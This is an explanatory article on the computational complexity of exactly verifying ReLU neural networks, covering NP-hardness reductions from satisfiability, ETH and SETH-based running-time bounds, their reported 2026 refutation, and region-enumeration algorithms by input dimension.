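# How Hard Is Exact Verification of Neural Networks? Running-Time Lower Bounds by Width, Depth and Input Dimension

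## What is exact verification, and what is a lower bound on its running time?

Exact verification of a neural network means deciding, with no false answers either way, whether the network's output stays inside an allowed set for every input from a given set. The set of inputs is usually infinite, so testing inputs one by one cannot prove that the output always stays inside the allowed set. An exact verifier must either prove this or find an input for which it is false. Researchers took up the problem because a tiny change to an input can make a trained network give a wrong output, and engineers use such networks in systems where a wrong output does harm. Researchers use complexity theory, the study of how much time a computation needs as the problem size grows, to ask whether every exact method must be slow and whether the running time is due to the input dimension, the depth, the width or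 the precision of the weights.

### Networks, regions and positivity

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network with input dimension d receives d real numbers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result and applies max(0, t) to each; every entry computed this way is a neuron. The output layer multiplies and adds but applies no max. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) counts each multiply-and-add step as a layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The width w is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. The encoding size N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the rule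 it has to obey, so weights with more digits make N larger even if the network's shape stays the same.

The rule consists of two polyhedra (sets described by finitely many linear inequalities), P in the input space and Q in the output space. The question is whether f(P) ⊆ Q, where f is the function the network computes. For an image classifier, P might contain every picture whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most one per cent, and Q every output in which the score for "stop sign" is at least as high as every other score.

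A finite procedure can answer this because a ReLU network is made up of finitely many affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), each applying on its own part of the input space. A neuron is active on an input if the number entering its max is positive. Once we know which neurons are active, we can remove every max, and the network becomes affine. The inputs that share one pattern of active neurons form a polyhedral piece of the input space, called a linear region. Within a region, we can check each inequality of Q with a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues describe an exact verifier that lists the regions and solves one linear program per region and inequality. This can be slow because the number of regions can be of the order of w^((ℓ−1)d).

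In the simplest case of verification, the network f has one output, the input is unrestricted, and the property to check is that the output never exceeds 0. The opposite question, whether some input x gives f(x) > 0, is called positivity. Because the two questions always have opposite answers, a program that solves one also solves the other in the same time. A lower bound for positivity is therefore also a lower bound for verification in general.

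A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 1/2.

- For x ≤ 0 neither neuron is active, and f(x) = −1/2.
- For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 only the first is active, and f(x) = x − 1/2, which rises to 1/2 at x = 1.
- For x ≥ 1 both are active, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) − 1/2 = 3/2 − x, which falls from 1/2.

So the answer to positivity is yes, and x = 1 is a witness, which can be checked by evaluating the network once. If the last bias is changed from −1/2 to −1, the three formulas become −1, x − 1 and 1 − x, none of which exceeds 0 in its own region. The answer is then no, and the proof has to cover all three regions because no single input can establish it.

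Two neurons have four possible on/off patterns, but only three occur here because the second neuron is active only when the first is. With two inputs, the neurons' boundaries could be crossing lines, and all four patterns could occur. In general, m neurons have 2^m possible patterns, but far fewer can occur when the input dimension d is low, so it makes sense to consider d separately from the size of the network.

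Many verifiers used in practice are incomplete, meaning that they can return a third answer, "unknown". Interval bound propagation, one of the heuristic methods that Froese and colleagues list, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Take the network with last bias −1 and let P be the inputs from 0 to 2. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. Combining the ends that give the largest output yields 2 − 2·0 − 1 = 1, so the method cannot exclude a positive output, although the true maximum is 0. These two values never occur together, because the first neuron outputs 2 only at x = 2, where the second outputs 1. The method does not track this dependence, so it returns "unknown".

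A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Exact verifiers are both. Soundness alone requires almost no running time, because a program can answer "unknown" to every question and still be sound. A sound program that runs faster than a lower bound for exact verification must therefore fail to reach a verdict on some networks.

### From reductions to exponents

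A lower bound on running time is a claim about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a single algorithm is enough to establish an upper bound. No one knows how to prove a strong lower bound for exact verification unconditionally, because a proof that positivity has no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove P ≠ NP, the central open problem of the field. The known lower bounds are therefore conditional. They show that if verification could be done faster than the bound, then so could another problem that people have long tried and failed to speed up.

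The other problem is usually 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each joining at most three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables makes every clause true. Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. In k-SAT, each clause may have up to k literals.

A polynomial-time reduction links the two problems. It quickly turns any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a positive output exactly when the formula has a solution. With a fast verifier, we could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly by translating the formula into a network and running the verifier on it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in the class NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and positivity is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on all networks.

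NP-hardness rules out running times of N², N¹⁰ and every other fixed power of N, but it is compatible with both 2^(√N) and 2^N. At N = 1,000, 2^(√N) is about 3 billion steps, which take an ordinary computer a few seconds, while 2^N is a number with more than 300 digits. To distinguish between them, we need a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, and we must track how much the reduction enlarges the instance. If the reduction turns a formula of size s into a network of size s², a verifier running in 2^(√N) time solves the formula in about 2^s time, which doesn't contradict the assumption. That reduction can therefore rule out only running times below 2^(√N).

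The usual sharper assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) time. The notation o(n) stands for any quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows, so ETH excludes running times of 2^(√n) and 2^(n/log n). In the original, slightly stronger wording, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) time, up to polynomial factors, and the value of c is left unspecified.

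ETH gives a bound in terms of the number of variables, n, but a reduction typically uses part of the network for each clause, and a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables can have over a million different clauses. If N grew like n³, ETH would exclude only running times of 2^(o(N^(1/3))). The sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proved with Francis Zane, solves this problem. For every ε > 0, it gives an algorithm that replaces a k-SAT formula with at most 2^(εn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most C·n clauses, where C depends on k and ε but not on n. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does.

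The algorithm looks for a group of entries that many clauses share. If some entry in the group is true, all those clauses hold, and one short clause can replace them. If every entry in the group is false, the algorithm can delete the group from each clause. It follows both branches and repeats until no group occurs too often.

*Hardness Amplification via Group Theory* (2024) therefore derives that hard 3-SAT instances may be assumed to have a number of clauses linear in n. If a program solved such sparse formulas in 2^(o(n)) time, we could solve an arbitrary formula by splitting it into 2^(εn) sparse ones and running the program on each. This would take 2^(εn + o(n)) time in total. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that is faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0, which contradicts ETH. A reduction that uses a constant number of neurons for each variable and each clause therefore produces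 a network with O(n) neurons, so ETH rules out exact verification in 2^(o(m)) time for networks with m neurons.

ETH does not specify the base of the exponential, so it does not distinguish 2^n from 1.3^n. At n = 100, that is the difference between about 10^30 steps and 2.5 × 10^11. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) gives the state-of-the-art running time for k-SAT as 2^((1−c/k)n), where c is a constant. This approaches 2^n as clauses get longer. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) conjectures that this is unavoidable. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in (2 − ε)^n time, up to polynomial factors. Researchers have used SETH to study whether a running time of 3^p could be reduced to 2.9^p for problems on graphs of small pathwidth p, a measure of how closely a graph resembles a path.

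### More than one measure of size

A running time stated only in terms of N does not distinguish a network with 5 inputs from one with 5,000. Parameterized complexity adds a second number k, the parameter, which might be the input dimension, the number of layers or the width. The running time can depend on k in very different ways. This table shows the number of steps for k = 10 and N = 1,000.

| Running time | Matching notion | Steps | If N doubles |
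|---|---|---|---|
| 2^k · N | fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) | about 10^6 | twice as many |
| N^k | XP | 10^30 | 1,024 times as many |
| no polynomial bound even at some constant k, for instance 2^N | para-NP-hard | about 10^301 | the square of that |

At a billion steps per second, 2^k · N takes a millisecond and N^k takes about 3 × 10^13 years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Both are polynomial in N for fixed k, but the exponent of N grows with k only in N^k. A problem is in FPT if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · N^c time, where c is a constant and f may be any function of k. It is in XP if there is a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed k, with an exponent that may grow with k. It is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard at some constant value of k, in which case it is not in XP unless P = NP. The 2^N in the table is only an example of a running time for such a problem,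 because para-NP-hardness, like NP-hardness, does not imply a particular exponent.

ReLU networks provide an example of each. A single layer of neurons is injective if no two inputs give the same output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides injectivity in (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial, which puts the problem in FPT for the parameter d. For 10 inputs the factor is about 2.6 × 10^10, whereas the older bound m^d gives 10^30 for a layer of m = 1,000 neurons. Verification by listing linear regions is an XP algorithm for d if the number of layers is constant. Froese and colleagues showed in 2026 that if the number of layers is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, so positivity is para-NP-hard for the parameter d alone.

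The standard way to show that a problem in XP is not in FPT starts from Clique, because NP-hardness does not settle the question. Clique asks whether a graph on n vertices has k vertices that are all joined to one another. Trying every group of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and nobody has found an FPT algorithm. Parameterized reductions then transfer this hardness to other problems. Such a reduction turns an instance with parameter k into one with the same answer and parameter k′, takes at most f(k) · N^c time, and keeps k′ below some function of k alone. An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT to networks fails this last condition for the input dimension d, since it may use a new input for every variable.

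The exponent in the lower bound also depends on the size of k′. Suppose a reduction turns the k-clique question on an n-vertex graph into a network with d = k inputs and size N polynomial in n. Then a verifier running in time N^(o(d)) would solve Clique in time n^(o(k)). If the reduction needs d = k² inputs, it rules out only verifiers running in time N^(o(√d)).

The W-hierarchy is a sequence of classes above FPT, defined using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate is large if it has at least three incoming wires, and small otherwise. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. A problem is in W[t] if it has a parameterized reduction to the question of whether a circuit of weft t and constant depth can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are 1. Clique is in W[1]. Its circuit has one input per vertex.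 For each pair of vertices that are not joined, a small gate checks that they are not both chosen, and one large AND combines the results. Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Its natural circuit needs a large OR for each vertex before the large AND, so it has weft 2.

The classes form a chain, FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP. Most researchers believe every inclusion is strict, but they have proved only that FPT and XP differ. W[1]-hardness is therefore strong evidence against an FPT algorithm, but it does not by itself rule out a running time of n^(√k). Ruling that out again requires an assumption about the exponent in the running time, such as ETH. Under ETH, no algorithm solves Clique in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time.

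### How far to trust the hypotheses

ETH and SETH were never proved, and since October 2026 there is good reason to think both are false. SETH was always the more doubtful of the two. In *Circuits and Backdoors*, Lampis (2024) called it "not universally believed" and cited Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist who had given it a rather low probability. Researchers used ETH much more widely as a working assumption, though Impagliazzo himself, in a 2012 lecture, gave the two hypotheses about a 50% chance of being true.

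On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had found an algorithm that refutes ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for every fixed k, the algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))). The exponent is a vanishing fraction of n, so ETH is false if the proofs are right. SETH is then false too, because the bound holds for every fixed k.

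Brunner and colleagues describe ETH as refuted, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* adds the condition "if the reported bounds hold". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams told AFP, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that they are helping to organise an independent review. It was still under way in November 2026. Both companies published computer-checked versions of their proofs, though OpenAI's covers a somewhat weaker running time that would still refute ETH. It seems most sensible to treat both hypotheses as probably false and to look for other support for every bound that rests on them.

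Lower bounds that rule out 2^(o(n)) time become only slightly weaker. Brunner and colleagues prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size N ≤ s^b, SH still rules out 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) time, where ETH ruled out 2^(o(N^(1/b))). The equivalence proof uses a version of sparsification whose parameter ε shrinks as n grows.

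SH is not enough to rule out running times of the form n^(o(k)). An algorithm that fast for Clique would yield a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT, but this need not save a fixed power in the exponent, so it is consistent with SH. Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate assumption, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. It concerns graphs whose vertices form k rows of k, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose a vertex from each row so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis states that no algorithm runs in 2^(o(k log k)) time. As Molter explains, this suffices to exclude f(k) · n^(o(k)) time for Clique, and it also implies FPT ≠ W[1]. The reported algorithms are not known to refute the hypothesis, but it is only weeks old, and its main support is that the obvious ways of applying those algorithms to it fail.

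SETH has no equally convenient replacement. The closest is the assumption that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2^n time. This assumption remains open according to Brunner and colleagues, but no suitable sparsification lemma is available for formulas with unlimited clause length.

None of this makes any existing verifier faster. Refuting ETH removes an obstacle to fast verification algorithms but does not provide such an algorithm. Using the new algorithms would require writing the verification question, including the arithmetic on the weights, as a 3-SAT formula with few enough variables to keep the saving. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is not achievable in practice. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, assumed OpenAI's proofs were correct and worked out the constants for OpenAI's sharpest method. For formulas with a bounded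 number of clauses per variable, the method's guaranteed running time drops below 2^n only when the number of variables plus clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

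## What does the standard reduction from satisfiability prove about running time?

The standard hardness proof for verification turns a 3-SAT formula into a small network with one input for each variable and one neuron for each clause. An early version appeared in the appendix of *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented an exact verifier and tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The appendix proves that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Yes" here means that some allowed input produces an output of a specified kind, so this problem, like positivity, is the opposite of verification.

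### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues represent true by 1 and false by 0, so the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, their network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the results for all clauses, and the output condition requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

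This works if every input is exactly 0 or 1. But the inputs are real numbers, and no set of linear inequalities allows 0 and 1 while excluding everything between them. Katz and colleagues therefore added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with ε very small. They required its value to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this forces x within ε of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are 0, which is a permitted value. The proof therefore fails. If we set every input to 1/2, the three literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause counts as true and the answer is "yes" for every 3-SAT formula, including those without a solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty expression with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which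 is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this part in a later, longer version of their paper.

The other half of the proof had a gap too. Katz and colleagues argued that an input with the required output is a certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. They did not show that such an input can be written with a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off state of every neuron as the certificate. Once these states are fixed, the remaining conditions form a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length. The original claim was therefore true, despite the gaps in both halves of its proof.

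The problem is in NP when the specification is a list of linear inequalities, but other specifications can make it harder. In *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, Sirri (2025) considered networks trained to solve 3-SAT and the requirement that they never accept an unsatisfiable formula. Checking this requirement is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

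Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In a separate result, they showed that it is NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. The network for that result has eight layers, counting the input layer, and more than two outputs for each variable of the formula, so the result does not show that the problem is NP-hard under both restrictions at once.

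### The reduction on a formula with three variables

A slight variation on Sälzer and Lange's one-hidden-layer network is the easiest to work through. The allowed inputs are the points of the cube [0,1]^n, with one coordinate for each variable. The network adds up two sorts of terms:

- for each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x from there on. It is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.
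- for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), which is 0 if the literals add up to at least 1.

The hidden layer can supply x as ReLU(x), because x is never negative on the cube. The total, g, has no negative terms, so it reaches 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. It therefore reaches 0 exactly when the formula has a solution.

In the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the literals of the second clause add up to (1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃), so its term is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The terms for the first and third clauses are ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1).

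| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of variable terms | Clause terms | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 1 |

The first row is a solution. In the fourth row every clause term is 0, and only the variable terms prevent the midpoint from being accepted as a solution. The faulty expression of Katz and colleagues did not exclude it. The last row gives a point reached by moving from the false assignment (0, 0, 0) towards making the first clause true. The clause term falls by 0.3, but the variable terms rise by the same amount.

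The same trade-off gives a useful margin: if the formula has no solution, g is at least 1 on the whole cube. To see this, take any input and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point is an assignment, so it makes some clause false. Every literal of that clause is 0 at the rounded point, so at the original input its value is just the distance by which we rounded. Let s be the sum of these distances over the clause. The clause term is at least 1 − s and the variable terms add up to at least s, so g ≥ 1. (This assumes that no variable occurs twice in a clause, which we can always arrange.)

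The network f = 1/2 − g therefore has a maximum of 1/2 if the formula has a solution, and never exceeds −1/2 if it has none. A verifier that decides whether f ≤ 0 everywhere on the cube also decides whether the formula has a solution.

### Other input sets

In their 2024 paper on injectivity, Froese and colleagues proved that verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard (its complement is NP-hard) for any input set that contains an open set, however small. They reduce from Positive Cut, the problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The edge weights are integers, some of them negative.

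The network has one input for each vertex and adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the edge's weight and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). If we divide the vertices into two groups and set the inputs to 1 on one group and 0 on the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Every other input is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of inputs that correspond to such divisions, and its output is the same combination of their outputs. So the output is positive somewhere exactly when some division has positive weight. Since the network has no biases, halving every input halves the output. We can therefore shrink an input with positive output until it fits into any small ball around 0, and use biases to move the ball to wherever the input set lies.

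Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their work. For the cube, this seems to overstate the novelty of their result. Sälzer and Lange's network computes n/2 − g, which together with the margin of 1 already shows that verification with a single output threshold is coNP-hard. The 2024 result of Froese and colleagues adds that the shape of the input set does not matter.

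The 3-SAT network can be extended in the same way, although none of these papers does so. We replace each variable term with ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1 for every real x. The margin argument then holds for all inputs, and rescaling places the cube inside any given ball. This version needs only four neurons per variable and one per clause, so it gives bounds on the exponent of the running time as well as NP-hardness.

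### Bounds by inputs and by unstable neurons

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network on the cube has d = n inputs and 2n + m neurons. These counts imply running-time bounds. The papers above do not derive such bounds for verification, so the derivations here are not taken from the literature. Froese and colleagues (2024) apply ETH only to injectivity and related problems.

If a verifier ran in (2 − ε)^d time, up to factors polynomial in N, we could build the network, run the verifier, and decide k-SAT in (2 − ε)^n time for every k, up to polynomial factors. This would contradict SETH. The bound also follows from the weaker assumption that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2^n time, because a clause needs one neuron however many literals it has, and the margin does not depend on clause length. The reduction doesn't need sparsification, because extra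 clauses add neurons but no inputs.

This bound is still weak in one respect, because it permits a running time of 3^d · N. A separate reduction from Clique gives a bound of the form N^(Ω(d)), with d in the exponent of the network's size.

A verifier's running time often depends more directly on the number of unstable neurons than on the number of inputs. A neuron is unstable if it is active on some allowed inputs and inactive on others. Every other neuron has the same state on all allowed inputs, so if these states are known, a verifier only has to consider both states of each of the k unstable neurons. This gives 2^k activation patterns, each of which it can check with linear programs, as it would a linear region. The total time is 2^k times a polynomial in N. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, as Sälzer and Lange observed.

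For k = 300 there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns. The verifier of Katz and colleagues needed far fewer cases because it splits a neuron into its two states only when necessary. Its proofs about individual aircraft networks took between about 59,000 and 548,000 case splits, and the splits were nested at most 69 deep for every property it settled. It timed out on some other properties. A lower bound doesn't contradict these results, because it applies to the hardest networks with k unstable neurons, not to every trained network.

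In the 3-SAT network, ReLU(x) is always active on the cube, but the n neurons ReLU(2x − 1) and the m clause neurons can change state, so k = n + m. Sparsification keeps this sum proportional to n. ETH therefore rules out 2^(o(k)) time, and the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(k^(1−ε)) time for every constant ε > 0. Under either assumption, enumeration is close to the best possible in the worst case, though only ETH implies the exponent must grow linearly with k.

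*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives the nearest published bound. Under ETH, it rules out 2^(o(n^c)) time for networks with n hidden neurons, where c is an unspecified positive constant. The exponent is weaker than the one derived above, but the bound applies even to programs that only estimate a network's robustness to within a factor of about ln n.

### Is 2 the right base for unstable neurons?

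Enumeration takes about 2^k time. The reduction does not settle whether 1.9^k or 1.1^k is possible, because it uses neurons for clauses as well as variables. If a formula has ten clauses for each variable, then k = 11n, and 2^n is only about 1.065^k. A verifier running in 1.07^k time would take about 2.1^n steps on the resulting network. This is slower than trying every assignment, so the reduction does not rule out such a verifier.

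Using SETH doesn't help. Its lower bound approaches a base of 2 only as clauses get longer, but longer clauses also raise the number of clauses per variable that sparsification guarantees, and the extra neurons cancel the gain. For any fixed clause length we get some base above 1, but its value is unknown. No published paper appears to determine the best base for k.

The question is simple to settle, however, if the input set may be any polyhedron, as the general definition of verification allows. In a construction by Sälzer and Lange, clauses need no ReLU neurons because the network outputs the sum of each clause's literals and the output condition requires each sum to be at least 1. We can impose these inequalities on the input instead. Let P be the set of points in the cube at which each clause's literals sum to at least 1, and let the network compute only the sum of the variable terms.

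If the formula has a solution, that solution lies in P and the output there is 0. If it has none, rounding any point of P as before makes some clause false, so the values of that clause's literals at the original point are the rounding distances. These add up to at least 1 because the original point is in P, so the output is at least 1. The network has at most one unstable neuron per variable, so k ≤ n, and a verifier running in (2 − ε)^k time would decide the formula in (2 − ε)^n time.

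So for general polyhedra the base 2 is optimal under SETH, and also under the assumption about clauses of unlimited length. This derivation is also not from the literature. It does not cover the most common practical question, which is whether the output stays below one threshold for all inputs in a box. There the clauses have to be part of the network, and the best base lies between some unspecified constant greater than 1 and an upper limit of 2.

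### Computing with a network whose weights are known

The same idea of encoding a formula as a network limits tasks other than verification. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard*, considered programs that receive a complete network, including all its weights, and have to compute a number or vector to within a given error. They studied three tasks:

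- integrating the network's output over a region, for example a cube
- solving the Poisson problem −Δu = f, a standard differential equation, when a network computes the right-hand side f
- multiplying a vector by a matrix with 2^d rows and columns, when a network computes each entry from the binary digits of its row and column numbers.

For integration, the reduction turns a k-SAT formula with n variables into a network. If the formula has no solution, the network outputs 0 on the whole cube [0,1]^n. If it has one, the network outputs 1 on a smaller cube at the corresponding corner, with sides of length δ slightly below 1/2. The integral is therefore either 0 or at least δ^n, so computing it with an error below δ^n/2 decides whether the formula has a solution. Under SETH, deciding this requires about 2^n steps, so computing the integral to within an error of ε requires about 1/ε steps.

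That was the bound in an earlier version of the paper. It left a gap between the bound and the roughly 1/ε² steps needed by Monte Carlo integration, which averages the output at random points. The current version closes the gap by showing that, under SETH, no algorithm can improve on the Monte Carlo rate by any fixed power for all such networks. Earlier work had ruled out faster methods that only evaluate the network at chosen points. Feischl and colleagues show that access to the weights does not help in the worst case.

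For the Poisson problem, the earlier version proves a bound of about 1/ε steps. The argument is similar, because a source f that is positive on a small region raises the solution u by an amount that one can bound from below. For a matrix with 2^n rows and columns, the earlier version shows that computing the product to a relative error of about 2^(−n/2) takes about 4^n steps, even with random sampling. The matrix has 4^n entries, so a compact description offers no real saving over writing it out in full.

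All three bounds depend on SETH, and Feischl and colleagues write that refuting it would be unexpected. Their simple argument for integration can be repaired in the same way as the bound for d above, although the paper doesn't do this. The construction works for clauses of any length, so the assumption about clauses of unlimited length again gives a lower bound of about 1/ε steps. However, the network's width may then grow like a higher power of n instead of linearly.

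The main reductions of Feischl and colleagues use three hidden layers, and their bounds for two hidden layers are weaker. Fast algorithms exist for integrating networks with one hidden layer, although verifying these networks is already coNP-hard. Their output is a weighted sum of neurons, so an algorithm can integrate each neuron separately and add the results. This method doesn't work for finding the maximum output, because the neurons may reach their largest values at different inputs.

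## How does the running time grow with the number of inputs?

A network with few inputs has far fewer linear regions than on/off patterns, so an exact verifier can list the regions if the input dimension d is small. In practice, a controller may read only a few sensors, and an image classifier may be checked only for changes in the brightness and contrast of one photograph, so that only two numbers vary. But the time needed to list the regions rises steeply with d, and we need a lower bound to tell whether a better method could avoid this growth.

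### Counting and listing the regions

In a network with one hidden layer, the inputs at which a neuron switches between active and inactive form a hyperplane, which is a point for d = 1, a line for d = 2 and a plane for d = 3. These hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, which are the linear regions. For d = 2, we can count the cells by adding the lines one at a time. The n-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces, and each piece cuts one existing cell in two. So n lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) cells. Ten lines produce at most 56 cells, far fewer than the 1,024 possible on/off patterns of ten neurons.

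In d dimensions the maximum number of cells is C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For fixed d this is O(n^d), and Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel showed in 1986 how to list all the cells in O(n^d) time.

With more hidden layers the boundaries are no longer straight, because the boundary of a later neuron bends wherever an earlier neuron changes state. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that deals with this layer by layer. For each region found so far, it stores the inequalities that describe the region and the affine functions that enter the next layer's neurons there. It starts with one region, the whole input space. Then it repeats three steps for every hidden layer and every stored region:

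1. Set each entering function equal to 0. This gives at most one hyperplane per neuron. List the cells of these hyperplanes.
2. Intersect the region with each cell. Use a linear program to check that the intersection still has full dimension, and discard it if not.
3. On each remaining piece, replace the inactive neurons by 0, keep the active ones as they are, and apply the next layer's weights and biases. The results are the entering functions for the next round.

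For example, suppose a network has one input x and the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) in its first hidden layer. Their boundaries at 0 and 1 divide the line into three regions. The second hidden layer has a single neuron, whose input is the example function from the first section, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 1/2. This function is constant at −1/2 for x ≤ 0, so that region stays whole. It crosses 0 at 1/2 and 3/2, which splits each of the other two regions in two. The algorithm ends with five regions, one fewer than the 3 × 2 = 6 that the counting bound allows.

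With d inputs, a layer of width w splits each region into O(w^d) pieces, so ℓ − 1 hidden layers produce O(w^((ℓ−1)d)) regions. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each has at most 56² = 3,136 regions, compared with about a million possible on/off patterns of its neurons. Enumerating the regions and checking each one against the specification with linear programs takes w^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) time.

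One hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions when the number of inputs d is 2, about 79 million when d is 5, and about 1.9 × 10^13 when d is 10. At one linear program per region and a million programs per second, checking every region takes a little over a minute for five inputs and more than seven months for ten.

Verification can be slightly faster if the network has one hidden layer and no biases. All the hyperplanes then pass through the origin, so the regions are cones. On a cone the network is linear, so its output at any point is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of its outputs along the cone's edges. Therefore, if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive on some edge. In 2024 Froese and colleagues used this to replace the list of regions with a list of edges. An edge lies on the intersection of d − 1 hyperplanes, so m neurons give at most 2m^(d−1)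 edges.

None of this proves that small d is the only easy case, because a problem with a huge number of regions can still have a fast algorithm that never lists them. For example, a single layer can have about m^d regions, yet the (d + 1)^d algorithm mentioned earlier decides whether the layer is injective. Until 2026 nobody knew whether positivity had a similar algorithm.

### Turning a graph into a network

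Froese and colleagues proved that it almost certainly has none, even for one hidden layer. They reduce from Multicolored Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. This is as hard as ordinary Clique with the same k, because any Clique instance can be converted by making k copies of its uncoloured graph, one in each colour, and joining two vertices from different copies if the originals are joined.

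The network has one input per colour, whose value is meant to encode a vertex of that colour. For every two colours, the network must check that the two encoded vertices are joined by an edge. This is awkward with one hidden layer, because each neuron receives a single weighted sum of the inputs and the output layer only adds up the neurons' outputs. The network can compare an input x, or the sum x + y of two inputs, with a list of numbers, but it cannot directly look up the pair (x, y) in a table.

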